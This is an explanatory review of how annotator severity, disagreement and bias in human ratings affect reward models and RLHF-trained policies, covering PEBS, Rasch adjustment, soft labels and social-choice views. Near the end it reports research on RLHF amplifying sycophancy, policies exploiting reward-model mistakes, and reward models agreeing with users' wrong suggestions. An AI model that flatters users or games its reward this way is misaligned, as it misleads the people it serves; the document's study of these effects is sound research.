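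The choice of scoring model can change the winner in this dataset, but we can't tell from the data which ranking is right, because there is no measure of quality apart from these ratings. A new panel could compare the leading models' summaries of the same articles, or someone could check each summary against a list of the article's main facts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept and say that a larger sample is needed to confirm them.

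### A correction for each annotator

PEBS, the method Raj proposed in a 2026 workshop paper, leaves the reward model alone and corrects how its output is converted into a particular person's scores. For each annotator it fits

score = slope × reward + offset + error

The offset is how many points this person gives to an answer with a reward of zero, and the slope is how many points they add for each unit of reward. PEBS then applies shrinkage:

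corrected value = w × annotator's own value + (1 − w) × average value

w = variance between annotators / (variance between annotators + sampling variance)

Suppose annotators' offsets have a variance of 4, and one annotator's offset is estimated at 8 points above average. The estimate is based on only a few ratings, so its sampling variance is 12. Its weight is 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, which shrinks the offset from +8 to +2. With four times as many ratings, the sampling variance would fall to 3, the weight would rise to 0.57 and the adjusted offset would be +4.6.

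Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, using ratings from 1,394 people who each scored between 6 and 144 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Their offsets had an estimated standard deviation of nearly 11 points (a variance of 115.7). Given the random error in these data, the weight on a person's own offset would be about 0.56 after 6 ratings and 0.97 after 144.

The test measured how closely each method predicted scores that it hadn't used for fitting. This table gives the root mean squared error, in points on the 100-point scale.

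| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 |
| Own slope and offset for each person | 23.73 |
| Own slope and offset with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a common line, which uses one slope and offset for everybody. Most of this reduction came from fitting each person separately, and shrinkage contributed the last 0.4 points. Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. Without it, separate fits needed 20 ratings per person to match the common line, whereas PEBS did better than the common line from 5 ratings. At around 3 ratings, PEBS did worse, and Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given at least 5.

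Most of the improvement came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets persisted even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers. A method needs no information about the answer to predict that someone who usually gives 80s will probably give another 80. On the PluriHarms harmfulness ratings, by contrast, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, while correcting both reduced the error by 9.66%.

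People in PRISM who asked easy questions may have received better answers than the reward model's scores indicated, so a positive offset isn't always leniency. The results also depend on how Raj divided the data. A random division can put answers from one conversation in both the training and test data, and a person's scores within a conversation are probably similar. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%, and a rival method that groups users into learned types did better, at 8.13%.

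### Better predictions, the same choices

PEBS and the common line both predicted the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs. Adjusting a person's slope and offset changes the predicted scores, but only a negative slope can reverse their order. Suppose the reward model gives two answers 0.9 and 0.4. For a person with a slope of 10 and an offset of 60, the predicted scores are 69 and 64. If the correction changes the slope to 6 and the offset to 45, they become 50.4 and 47.4, and the same answer still scores higher. One person in the PRISM data had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this did not change the measured accuracy.

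Raj argues that the correction still matters because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of the gap between two rewards. The correction reduced the average loss on held-out PRISM pairs by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of pairs produced the gain. Raj attributes the gain to people with unusual offsets. However, an offset that applies to both answers cancels in the loss, so the improvement for these pairs must have come from the slopes.

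The method improved results by only 0.47% on MultiPref's five-point preference labels. Raj's formula, which predicts the improvement from the variances in a small pilot sample, had predicted 17.96%. The formula was much more accurate for PRISM, where it predicted 8.43% and the actual improvement was 8.58%. Raj explains that MultiPref's ordinal labels violate the formula's assumption of normally distributed effects. A developer with similar data therefore couldn't use the formula to decide whether the correction was worthwhile.

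### Two large failures

Raj also ran the method on HelpSteer2, with mixed results. The dataset does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five annotators. Each test used a reward model trained to predict coherence scores.

| Starting model | Improvement in predicting coherence |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42.15% |
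| Mistral-Small-22B | 19.99%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −109.76% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171.16% |

An improvement of −171% means that the error was 2.7 times as large as with the common line. Raj counts both Yi-1.5-34B and Llama-3-8B as Llama-family models, but both also had reward models that gave nearly every answer one of very few values. A slope fitted to such rewards is unreliable because the rewards barely vary. When Raj trained the same models to predict verbosity instead, the correction improved coherence predictions by about 43% for both but made verbosity predictions worse.

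These tests show that PEBS can fail badly when the reward model is poor, so developers have reason to check the correction on held-out ratings each time the reward model changes. The tests did not measure severity, because they did not compare different annotators' scores.

### The correction in policy training

The results so far concern predicted scores, but Raj also reports, in a single sentence, a small experiment with policy training. It trained a policy based on Qwen-2.5-7B against a public reward model, with and without the PEBS correction. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached 1.0, while the corrected reward did not. The reported gap between the two was 2.16, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

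That would be an important result if it held generally, but there is a simpler explanation to rule out. For any one user, the offset doesn't affect the best policy, and a smaller slope acts like a heavier KL penalty. The corrected reward may have held up only because its scale was smaller, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. Raj could test this by multiplying the uncorrected reward by one constant for all users and training again.

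Raj also used the corrected reward to relabel preference pairs, then trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.81 points for a Llama model in one run, and by an average of 12.90 points for a Mistral model over seven runs. But if slopes are positive and the same person's slope and offset apply to both answers, the corrected and uncorrected rewards pick the same winner, so relabelling with the uncorrected reward should produce identical labels. The gains may come mostly from replacing people's noisy choices with a model's more consistent ones, rather than from correcting for differences in how people use the scale.

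### When everyone rates everything

Correcting for annotator severity did not change the team scores in *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of team proposals. The four annotators' mean scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, which would normally be a reason to distrust the scores. But all four annotators scored all 148 submissions, so their differences in severity affected every team's average equally.

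The four raters still disagreed in ways that no severity correction could fix. The correlations between their scores for the teams were only 0.35 to 0.55. Three of them scored teams that used AI differently from teams that did not, while the fourth scored the two groups about the same. An analyst who relied on the fourth rater alone would have reached a different conclusion, even after adjusting the scores for severity.

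*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) gives an idea of how much harm comes from mixing annotators. The researchers used 140 English essays that 80 people had each scored overall and on ten specific aspects. They kept the 12 people whose infit was between 0.5 and 1.5 on every aspect, and used a Rasch model to calculate adjusted scores from their ratings. They then measured how well a single annotator's ranking of the essays matched the ranking from the adjusted scores.

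| Scores compared with the adjusted scores | Correlation, overall quality | Correlation, involvement |
|---|---|---|
| One person scores every essay (mean of 12 people) | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| A randomly chosen person scores each essay | 0.775 | 0.644 |

Severity can't affect the ranking when one person scores every essay, but it can when a different person scores each one. The drop from the first row to the second therefore roughly measures the effect of mixed severity. It was between 0.01 and 0.05 on all eleven scales, and was largest for involvement, which is how engaged the writer seems. Far more of the mismatch was present even when one person scored every essay, so that part must come from random error and from differences in what people value.

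The loss would probably have been larger with all 80 annotators, because they agreed less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality was 0.297 in the full group and 0.579 among the chosen 12. The same 12 also supplied the adjusted scores, so both rows look better than they would against an independent standard.

Bannò and colleagues don't compare the adjusted scores with the plain average of all 12 people's scores. But when the same people rate every essay, a basic Rasch model ranks the essays by their total scores, so the plain average would put them in the same order. The exception is where the researchers had grouped the overall scores into 11 bands before fitting the model.

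### Repeating an evaluation

Most evaluations don't have the budget for every rater to rate every item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested cheaper designs on machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, and the researchers converted the errors into penalty points. Three translators judged every system's version of each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller evaluations by selecting subsets of these judgements.

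They had no correct ranking to compare against, so they measured stability. For each pair of simulated evaluations with the same design, they checked whether every statistically significant difference in the first had the same direction in the second. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs for which this was true.

The stability of the rankings depended heavily on which translator judged which translations. For English-German, rankings were about twice as stable when one translator judged all the systems' versions of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without regard to system or document. Giving each translator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though usually less. That design protects against a translator who is harsh in general, but not against one who is strict about certain kinds of text.

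Standardising each translator's scores helped most when the evaluation design was poor, such as when assignment was unrestricted or a few translators did most of the work. For English-Chinese, it could make an unrestricted design as stable as one that kept each document's translations together. With a good design, the benefit was often small, particularly for English-German evaluations with many documents.

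Standardising still had something to correct in the good designs. A harsh translator who calls many errors major rather than minor produces larger differences between systems as well as larger penalties, so the documents they rate count for more in the raw average.

Riley and colleagues point out that a stable ranking may still be wrong. If every translator disliked the same harmless phrasing, repeated evaluations would give consistent but biased results. The simulations also assigned work at random, which favours standardisation. If the worst systems had gone to particular translators, subtracting those translators' means would have hidden some of the real difference in quality.

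Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, judging many documents once each gave more stable rankings than judging half as many twice. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five annotators per output. The advice differs because estimating severity requires annotators to judge some of the same outputs, whereas systems can be ranked without estimating severity if each annotator judges every system.

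### When raw means are enough

| Who rates what | Effect of constant severity on a ranking by raw means | What adjustment can add |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates every output | None | Nothing, under a basic Rasch model |
| Each person rates every system's answer to a prompt | None on the order of the systems | Less influence for people who spread their scores widely |
| Many people, assigned at random | Noise that shrinks as more people take part | Less noise |
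| Different people for different systems, with some shared outputs | Bias | A correction, if severity is stable |
| Different people for different systems, nothing shared | Bias | No reliable correction |

Random assignment needs a lot of people, and extra ratings from the same few are no substitute. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of half a point, and each of two systems goes to its own randomly chosen group of k annotators. Severity then adds an error to the difference between the systems' means with a standard deviation of

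0.5 × √(2 / k)

With 5 annotators per system, the error is 0.32, however many outputs each annotator rates. A system that is really better by 0.2 points will then score lower about 26% of the time. With 50 annotators per system, the error is 0.10, and the better system scores lower about 2% of the time.

Raw means are most misleading when annotator assignment is correlated with whatever the developer is comparing. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model here, because an LLM scored by a lenient judge could otherwise outrank one scored by a strict judge. Comparisons over time can have the same problem. If a strict annotator leaves halfway through a project, scores rise even if the system has not improved. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two annotators, keeping at least one annotator across all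 batches, and estimating severity within batches before reporting any trend.

Developers who have both raw and adjusted scores can compare the two rankings to check how much a conclusion depends on the adjustment. If the rankings differ, they can repeat the analysis, leaving out one annotator at a time. With the summarisation data, the obvious first step would be to leave out annotator 10 and see whether the human-feedback models still come first.

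## Should contested comparisons be dropped, kept or weighted?

Suppose five annotators compare answers A and B, and three of them prefer A. If everyone preferred A but 20% of labels were mistakes, they would vote 3 to 2 for A about 20% of the time. If tastes were evenly divided, they would do so 31% of the time. One such vote is weak evidence of a real division, so a developer has to decide how to train on it without knowing whether mistakes or differing tastes caused the split.

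### Five treatments of a 3 to 2 vote

The last column gives the reward gap, A minus B, that would fit this pair best if no other pairs mattered.

| Treatment | What the model trains on | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for A | No limit |
| Dropping the pair | Nothing | Depends on other pairs |
| Keeping every label | Three labels for A, two for B | 0.41 |
| Soft label | One label, 60% A and 40% B | 0.41 |
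| Error-corrected loss, assuming 20% slips | Three labels for A, two for B | 0.69 |

A majority vote produces the same label whether annotators split 3 to 2 or agree 5 to 0. When three of five annotators prefer response A to response B, training on the majority label keeps widening the reward gap between them, even after the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which matches the annotators' split.

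Dropping contested comparisons is common advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards pairs with under 70% agreement. A vote of 2 to 1 is 67%, so the pipeline keeps only unanimous pairs. In MultiPref, dropping the contested pairs would remove 39% of the data. The reward model will still have to score answers like A and B, and will extrapolate from pairs on which people agreed. If longer answers usually win in those pairs, it will probably favour them in contested pairs too.

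A soft label is the share of annotators on each side. For this pair the loss is

loss = −0.6 × log σ(gap) − 0.4 × log σ(−gap)

Keeping every label gives five times this loss, so the two treatments differ only in how much weight the pair gets. Developers must also decide how to handle ties. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* excludes them when calculating vote shares for MultiPref, so a pair with two votes for A and two ties counts as 100% for A.

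An error-corrected loss applies the earlier formula for random slips to the model's predictions, replacing σ(gap) with e + (1 − 2e) × σ(gap), where e is the share of wrong labels. With e at 0.2, a recorded share of 60% implies that 67% really prefer A. With e at 0.4, a unanimous pool would produce a 60% share, so the gap again has no limit. This loss also reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. If the model puts A 4 points ahead and e is 0.2, a label for B produces a gradient on the gap of size 0.98 under the standard loss and 0.05 under the corrected one. This is useful if the label was a misclick, but it also reduces the influence of labels from people with unusual tastes.

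Wang and colleagues' filter for HelpSteer2-Preference keeps only the three closest judgements on each pair, which can hide a split. If three people call A slightly better and two call B much better, the filter keeps the three votes for A, and the pair enters training as a unanimous slight preference for A. The published HelpSteer2 ratings leave out pairs with high disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that the release contains aggregated scores without annotator identities, so a developer who has only those scores can't handle the disagreement another way.

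*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates error from disagreement differently. It filters out some pairs as annotation errors, and counts disagreement as legitimate when annotators agree on the winner but differ over whether the loser is normal or bad. A 3 to 2 split over the winner doesn't meet that description. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that merging labels and excluding hard items both assume a single underlying answer that disagreement has obscured.

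### Training on high and low agreement

In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor tested how annotator agreement in the training data affects a reward model. They started with 64,832 judgements that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on summaries of Reddit posts, and kept the pairs that more than one person had judged. They used these to build four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other random pairs.

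The model trained on the spread of agreement levels learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst, unsurprisingly, since an 11 to 11 vote gives a model no preference to learn. More surprisingly, the model trained on the highest agreement wasn't the best. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is much worse than the other, so a model can predict their choices from superficial faults such as bad grammar.

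They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation for each set's most accurate model, where 1 means the model ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Consistency here means factual agreement with the article.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
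| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the set with a spread of agreement levels was best at assessing coherence and relevance, while the model trained on the highest-agreement set was best at assessing factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that models learn different aspects of quality from the different sets. But they also say the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set, and the models trained on those two sets still differ by 0.34 on consistency. Only one model is reported per set, so some of these differences could be due to chance in sampling or training.

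Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarisation model, T5-small, and scored its summaries with three versions of ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. The spread gave the highest scores before overfitting set in, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The highest-agreement set produced no improvement on two of the three versions. ROUGE is a weak test here because a model could write better summaries in different words without scoring higher. On the expert ratings, the three versions had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.25 with coherence, well below those of the spread's reward model.

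### Training on large reward gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, used it to score both answers in every training pair, and kept the pairs with the largest score gaps. They then trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a policy. To evaluate the policy, they measured how often GPT-4 rated its answer above the one the original annotator had preferred.

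| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best filtered subsets kept 40% to 60% of the pairs. Picking the best of several sizes favours both filtered and random subsets over the full data, and for Mistral a random 60% of the pairs beat the full set by 4.5 points, so these figures are fairly noisy. But filtering by gap beat the best random subset by 6 to 9 points in all three cases. Filtering also helped when Lin and colleagues trained a policy directly with DPO.

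The reward models' accuracy on held-out human choices barely changed, but the average probability they assigned to the answer people preferred rose. Lin and colleagues call this average "calibrated accuracy", though a model can raise it just by becoming more confident.

Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that most datasets record one label per pair. If a share p of people would prefer the recorded winner, the standard loss behaves as though p were 100%. They calculate the resulting error in the loss as

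average squared error = average of (1 − p)² × average of (reward gap)²

The formula doesn't establish that clear pairs are better, because they have a smaller first factor but a larger gap. The first factor is 0.16 for a pair with 60% agreement and 0.01 for one with 90%. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the gaps are 0.41 and 2.20, and multiplying the first factor by the squared gap gives 0.026 and 0.048. The formula gives a stronger reason to use soft labels, which would remove the error without dropping any pairs. Lin and colleagues reject repeated labelling as too expensive, because estimating a 60% share to within 10 percentage points would take 93 annotators.

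### Pairs that the reward model gets wrong

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined the same Anthropic data using two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, one from before training on the data and one from after. Training raised the share of pairs in which the model scored the human-preferred answer higher from 57% to 74%. Its scores still contradicted the human label in the other 26%, including 8% where they had matched it before training.

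To find out why, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 73% of pairs these labels gave neither answer an advantage, and when the researchers read some pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either. Where GPT-4 Turbo favoured one answer, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times.

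This pattern would arise if many of the stubborn pairs had wrong labels, but also if the two language models, having learned from large amounts of similar text, both favored qualities that the annotators didn't. Repeat votes from people would help decide between these explanations, but Revel and colleagues didn't collect any. They also didn't retrain the reward model without the ambiguous pairs, so their finding justifies inspecting such pairs but doesn't show that removing them helps.

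### Why the results differ

Gooding and Mansoor disagree with Lin and colleagues less than it seems. Both teams got poor results from the least clear pairs. When Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest gaps, accuracy fell below 50%. They also report that performance dropped when they filtered most heavily. They suggest that the remaining preferences had become too simple, which is close to Gooding and Mansoor's explanation.

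Data size could explain part of the remaining difference. Gooding and Mansoor's highest-agreement set had 2,000 pairs from the very top of the range. Lin and colleagues filtered about 120,000 pairs, so even the top 40% contained some 48,000, enough to include a lot of variety.

The two studies also measured different things. Gooding and Mansoor counted votes from several people. The Anthropic data have only one annotator per prompt, so Lin and colleagues instead used the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. They checked this substitute by asking GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and on under 40% in the fifth with the smallest. But repeated answers from one AI judge can't show whether people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang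 and colleagues found that reward gaps were nearly useless for picking out strongly contested pairs, so Lin and colleagues' filter may leave many of them in. The filter also ignores the direction of the gap, so it keeps pairs where the reward model scores the response the annotator rejected much higher.

The tests also differ. A random sample of human judgements includes many close pairs, and a model trained only on easy pairs has had no training on close ones. A GPT-4 win rate measures how often GPT-4 picks a policy's answers, and training on clear, widely shared preferences may be enough to score well. Overall results can also hide large differences on individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* found that MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked six language models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with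 a probability of 0.86.

### Soft labels and agreement weights

More recent experiments use newer models and larger datasets, but none of those below repeats the four-set design. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3 reward models on four datasets, using either soft labels or majority votes. Majority votes gave moderate gains in accuracy but made the predicted probabilities worse. After training on PersonalLLM, which uses reward models in place of annotators, accuracy on human preferences was 59.5% with majority votes and 59.2% with soft labels. The cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.251 with majority votes and 0.729 with soft labels. Giving every pair a 50% chance would score 0.693, so both models were overconfident, the majority-vote model far more so.

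Majority voting produces this overconfidence even when the annotators are careful. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of five will have a majority for A 68% of the time. A reward model trained on such majorities learns a reward gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41. If 90% prefer A, the gap is 4.75 instead of 2.20.

Fang and colleagues also trained policies against reward models based on MultiPref and scored the results with another reward model. The two kinds of label did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning the policy trained against the majority-vote reward model deteriorated quickly. As in Raj's policy experiment, the difference may come only from the scale of the rewards. Tuning the KL penalty separately for each reward model would test this.

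Soft labels also have supporters outside preference data. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators persistently disagree, the correct training target is the distribution of their votes, which a single label approximates poorly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes soft labels as especially natural for subjective questions and cites several settings where they improved predictions. Five votes give only a rough estimate of the share of annotators who prefer a response, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, but these errors partly cancel when a model learns from thousands of similar pairs.

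Agreement can also indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons into short lists ranked by agreement and trains the gaps between the two responses' rewards to follow the same order. A pair with a 4 to 0 vote should get a larger gap than one with a 3 to 1 vote, but the developer doesn't have to specify how much larger. The preferred response should get the higher reward in both pairs.

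On MultiPref, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 points over standard Bradley-Terry training, averaged over 30 runs. It matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The method makes good use of split votes, but the majority still decides which response wins, so one annotator who disagrees with the other three can only shrink the gap. The method also discards ties, and Kaufmann and colleagues haven't yet tested it in training a language-model policy.

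There's some evidence that moderately clear comparisons work best for DPO too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) compared training data from several pairs of language models and got the best policy when the average preference probability was 0.74. When one model was much better, the other model's answers were too weak for the policy to learn much from them. When the two were nearly equal, the method couldn't distinguish attentive users from careless ones.

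These experiments give little support for training on near-even votes as though they had a clear winner. When each pair has several votes, soft labels or agreement weights are safer defaults than dropping every split pair. Filtering by reward gap is best supported for large datasets with one label per pair, where developers have no vote shares to use.

### What are annotators for?

A developer can't use accuracy to decide what to do with a dissenting vote before deciding whose judgement the model should follow. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the people the system affects.

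| Role of annotators | Meaning of the two votes for B | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Two people may have misapplied the designers' standard | The designers can decide, or use the majority |
| Evidence about a fact | Some evidence that A is wrong | Majority vote, or more expert opinions |
| Evidence about a community's views | About 40% of the community may prefer B | Soft label |
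| Authority | Two people with a right to be heard voted for B | Whatever procedure is fair |

Coyne finds the first role in OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Under this view, the designers can overrule all five annotators, and a soft label may mislead by preserving disagreement that is only noise.

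If the annotators are judging a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, each vote is evidence about the answer. If each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, a 3 to 2 vote for A gives a 70% chance that A is right, the same as asking one person, because two votes on each side cancel. A 5 to 0 vote would give 99%. Coyne considers a majority label defensible here, but disagreement about a fact is also a good reason to consult someone who knows the answer.

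Offensiveness is different because, on Coyne's account, annotators are supposed to report the community's standards. A 60% share is then what the annotation is meant to measure. Dropping the pair would hide the division, and removing annotators for low agreement would distort the estimate. The annotators also have to represent the community.

The third role applies to questions such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable starting point, especially if people who lose one vote can win others. That condition can fail in preference data. If 40% of annotators always prefer brief answers, large panels will outvote them whenever length is the issue. Another option is to set each group's weight in advance, as in the "jury learning" method that Coyne cites. If the three votes for A come from one group and the two for B from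 another, a jury that weights the groups equally would be tied.

Coyne argues that paid annotators can have authority even though the company writes the questions and could ignore the answers, because an organisation can bind itself to decisions by people it appoints, as governments do with independent agencies. But the annotators must be representative, and the company must accept their decisions. A company that claims public authority for its labels but keeps the power to overrule them would be shifting responsibility for decisions it still controls.

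Unclear instructions can also create contested pairs. OpenAI asked annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own judgement or community standards. Coyne suggests that such ambiguity may partly explain low agreement. If two annotators were answering different questions, rewriting the instructions would help more than changing the loss.

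Coyne mainly recommends collecting separate judgements on separate qualities and treating each differently. For example, designers could settle matters of style themselves and use soft labels for offensiveness. A single overall preference makes that impossible, because the two votes for B might be about tone, accuracy or both. Separate judgements cost more to collect, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts, which Coyne acknowledges raises the same question about whose judgement should prevail.

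### Voting theory and its limits

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions, when deciding who should give input, what form it should take and how to combine it. Developers already make these choices, often without saying so. For example, standard training on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule, under idealised conditions.

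Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority labels form a cycle, so no set of reward scores can match all three. The Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving every answer the same reward. To the developer, this would look like indifference, although each annotator had a definite favourite.

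Conitzer and colleagues raise the concern that feedback from diverse people might be inconsistent and make the system's behaviour inconsistent too. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), social choice theory has exposed cases in which alignment methods violate desirable rules for combining preferences, but classical social choice alone misses distinctive aspects of alignment. One obvious difference is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model must score answers that nobody has voted on.

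*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that voting rules more complex than choosing the most popular option often need richer information, such as full rankings, which most preference datasets lack. Researchers are working on rules that handle incomplete rankings, but a developer who wants to use them may need to collect different data.

Coyne adds that no rule for combining votes can repair problems in how a company recruits and instructs its annotators. For example, if the company has screened out people who disagree with its researchers, a 3 to 2 vote among those who remain is weak evidence of how the public would divide.

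## How do annotators' biases reach the behaviour of the trained model?

A bias in the labels affects behaviour only if it changes the reward and the changed reward then changes the policy. Policy training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher. The policy maximises expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, the quantity

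reward − τ × log(new probability / starting probability)

is the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, moving a little probability towards it would improve the total. Rearranging for two answers gives

new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

A gap of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 7 when τ is 0.1 and by about 55 when τ is 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same gap means annotators choose the longer answer only 55% of the time.

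| Longer answer's share before training | After training, τ = 0.1 | After training, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% |

The bias matters most when the answers are close in quality. If the shorter answer should get a reward 0.5 higher, the bias cuts its lead to 0.3, but training still makes it more common. With τ at 0.1, its odds rise 20-fold instead of 148-fold.

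Best-of-n has no τ, so even a tiny gap in reward decides between otherwise equal answers. If 10% of samples are long and these always score slightly higher, best-of-16 returns a long answer 81% of the time and best-of-64 almost always does. A tiny bias has less influence when other qualities also affect the reward.

### Why real training falls short of the optimum

The formula assumes that training finds the best possible policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that real policies have limited capacity and developers have limited computing power. Reinforcement learning also works from sampled answers, so it can hardly reinforce an answer that the starting model almost never produces. Developers may also stop training early. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, infer from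 public information that OpenAI has done so.

The spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy learns. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the reward model's accuracy combined with the variance of its scores for the starting policy's answers best predicted how much true reward improved after one pass through the data. If all those answers score about the same, the policy has little to learn from. Annotators' random errors shrink the gaps between scores, so they could slow training even when they don't change how the answers rank.

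Incomplete training may limit the bias, but an imperfect reward model can also make results worse than the formula implies. In the same experiments, true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a learned reward, and could then fall as the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes.

### From labels to rewards

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether reward models rely too much on five features of an answer: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models'. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

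The researchers looked for a source of the reward models' biases in 2,500 examples from their training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people also tended to prefer lists, so the models' preference for them mostly matched human judgement. But for jargon and vagueness, the models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time.

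The reward models could have produced these results without magnifying the 54.4% preference for jargon into a much larger reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.18, but if two answers differ only in jargon, even a gap that small makes the reward model prefer the one with more jargon every time. The correlations count only which answer the model preferred, so they would look strong even if the model had learned the preference at its original size. This can't explain why people leaned the other way in the rewritten pairs. They may have noticed the jargon more when little else differed.

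Bharadwaj and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the training data. They added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, then trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 17.1 points for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the original models hadn't favoured more than people did. So the labels can move these preferences in either direction, and a correction can go too far.

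Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found signs of overcorrection for length bias in an audit of five reward models. They paired incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either concise or padded. An older model favoured padding, while several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, penalised it enough to choose more incorrect answers.

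The audit also found that:

- Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.
- All five models favoured some positions in a list of options over others.
- When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases, even though the researchers included only questions that each model got right without the suggestion.
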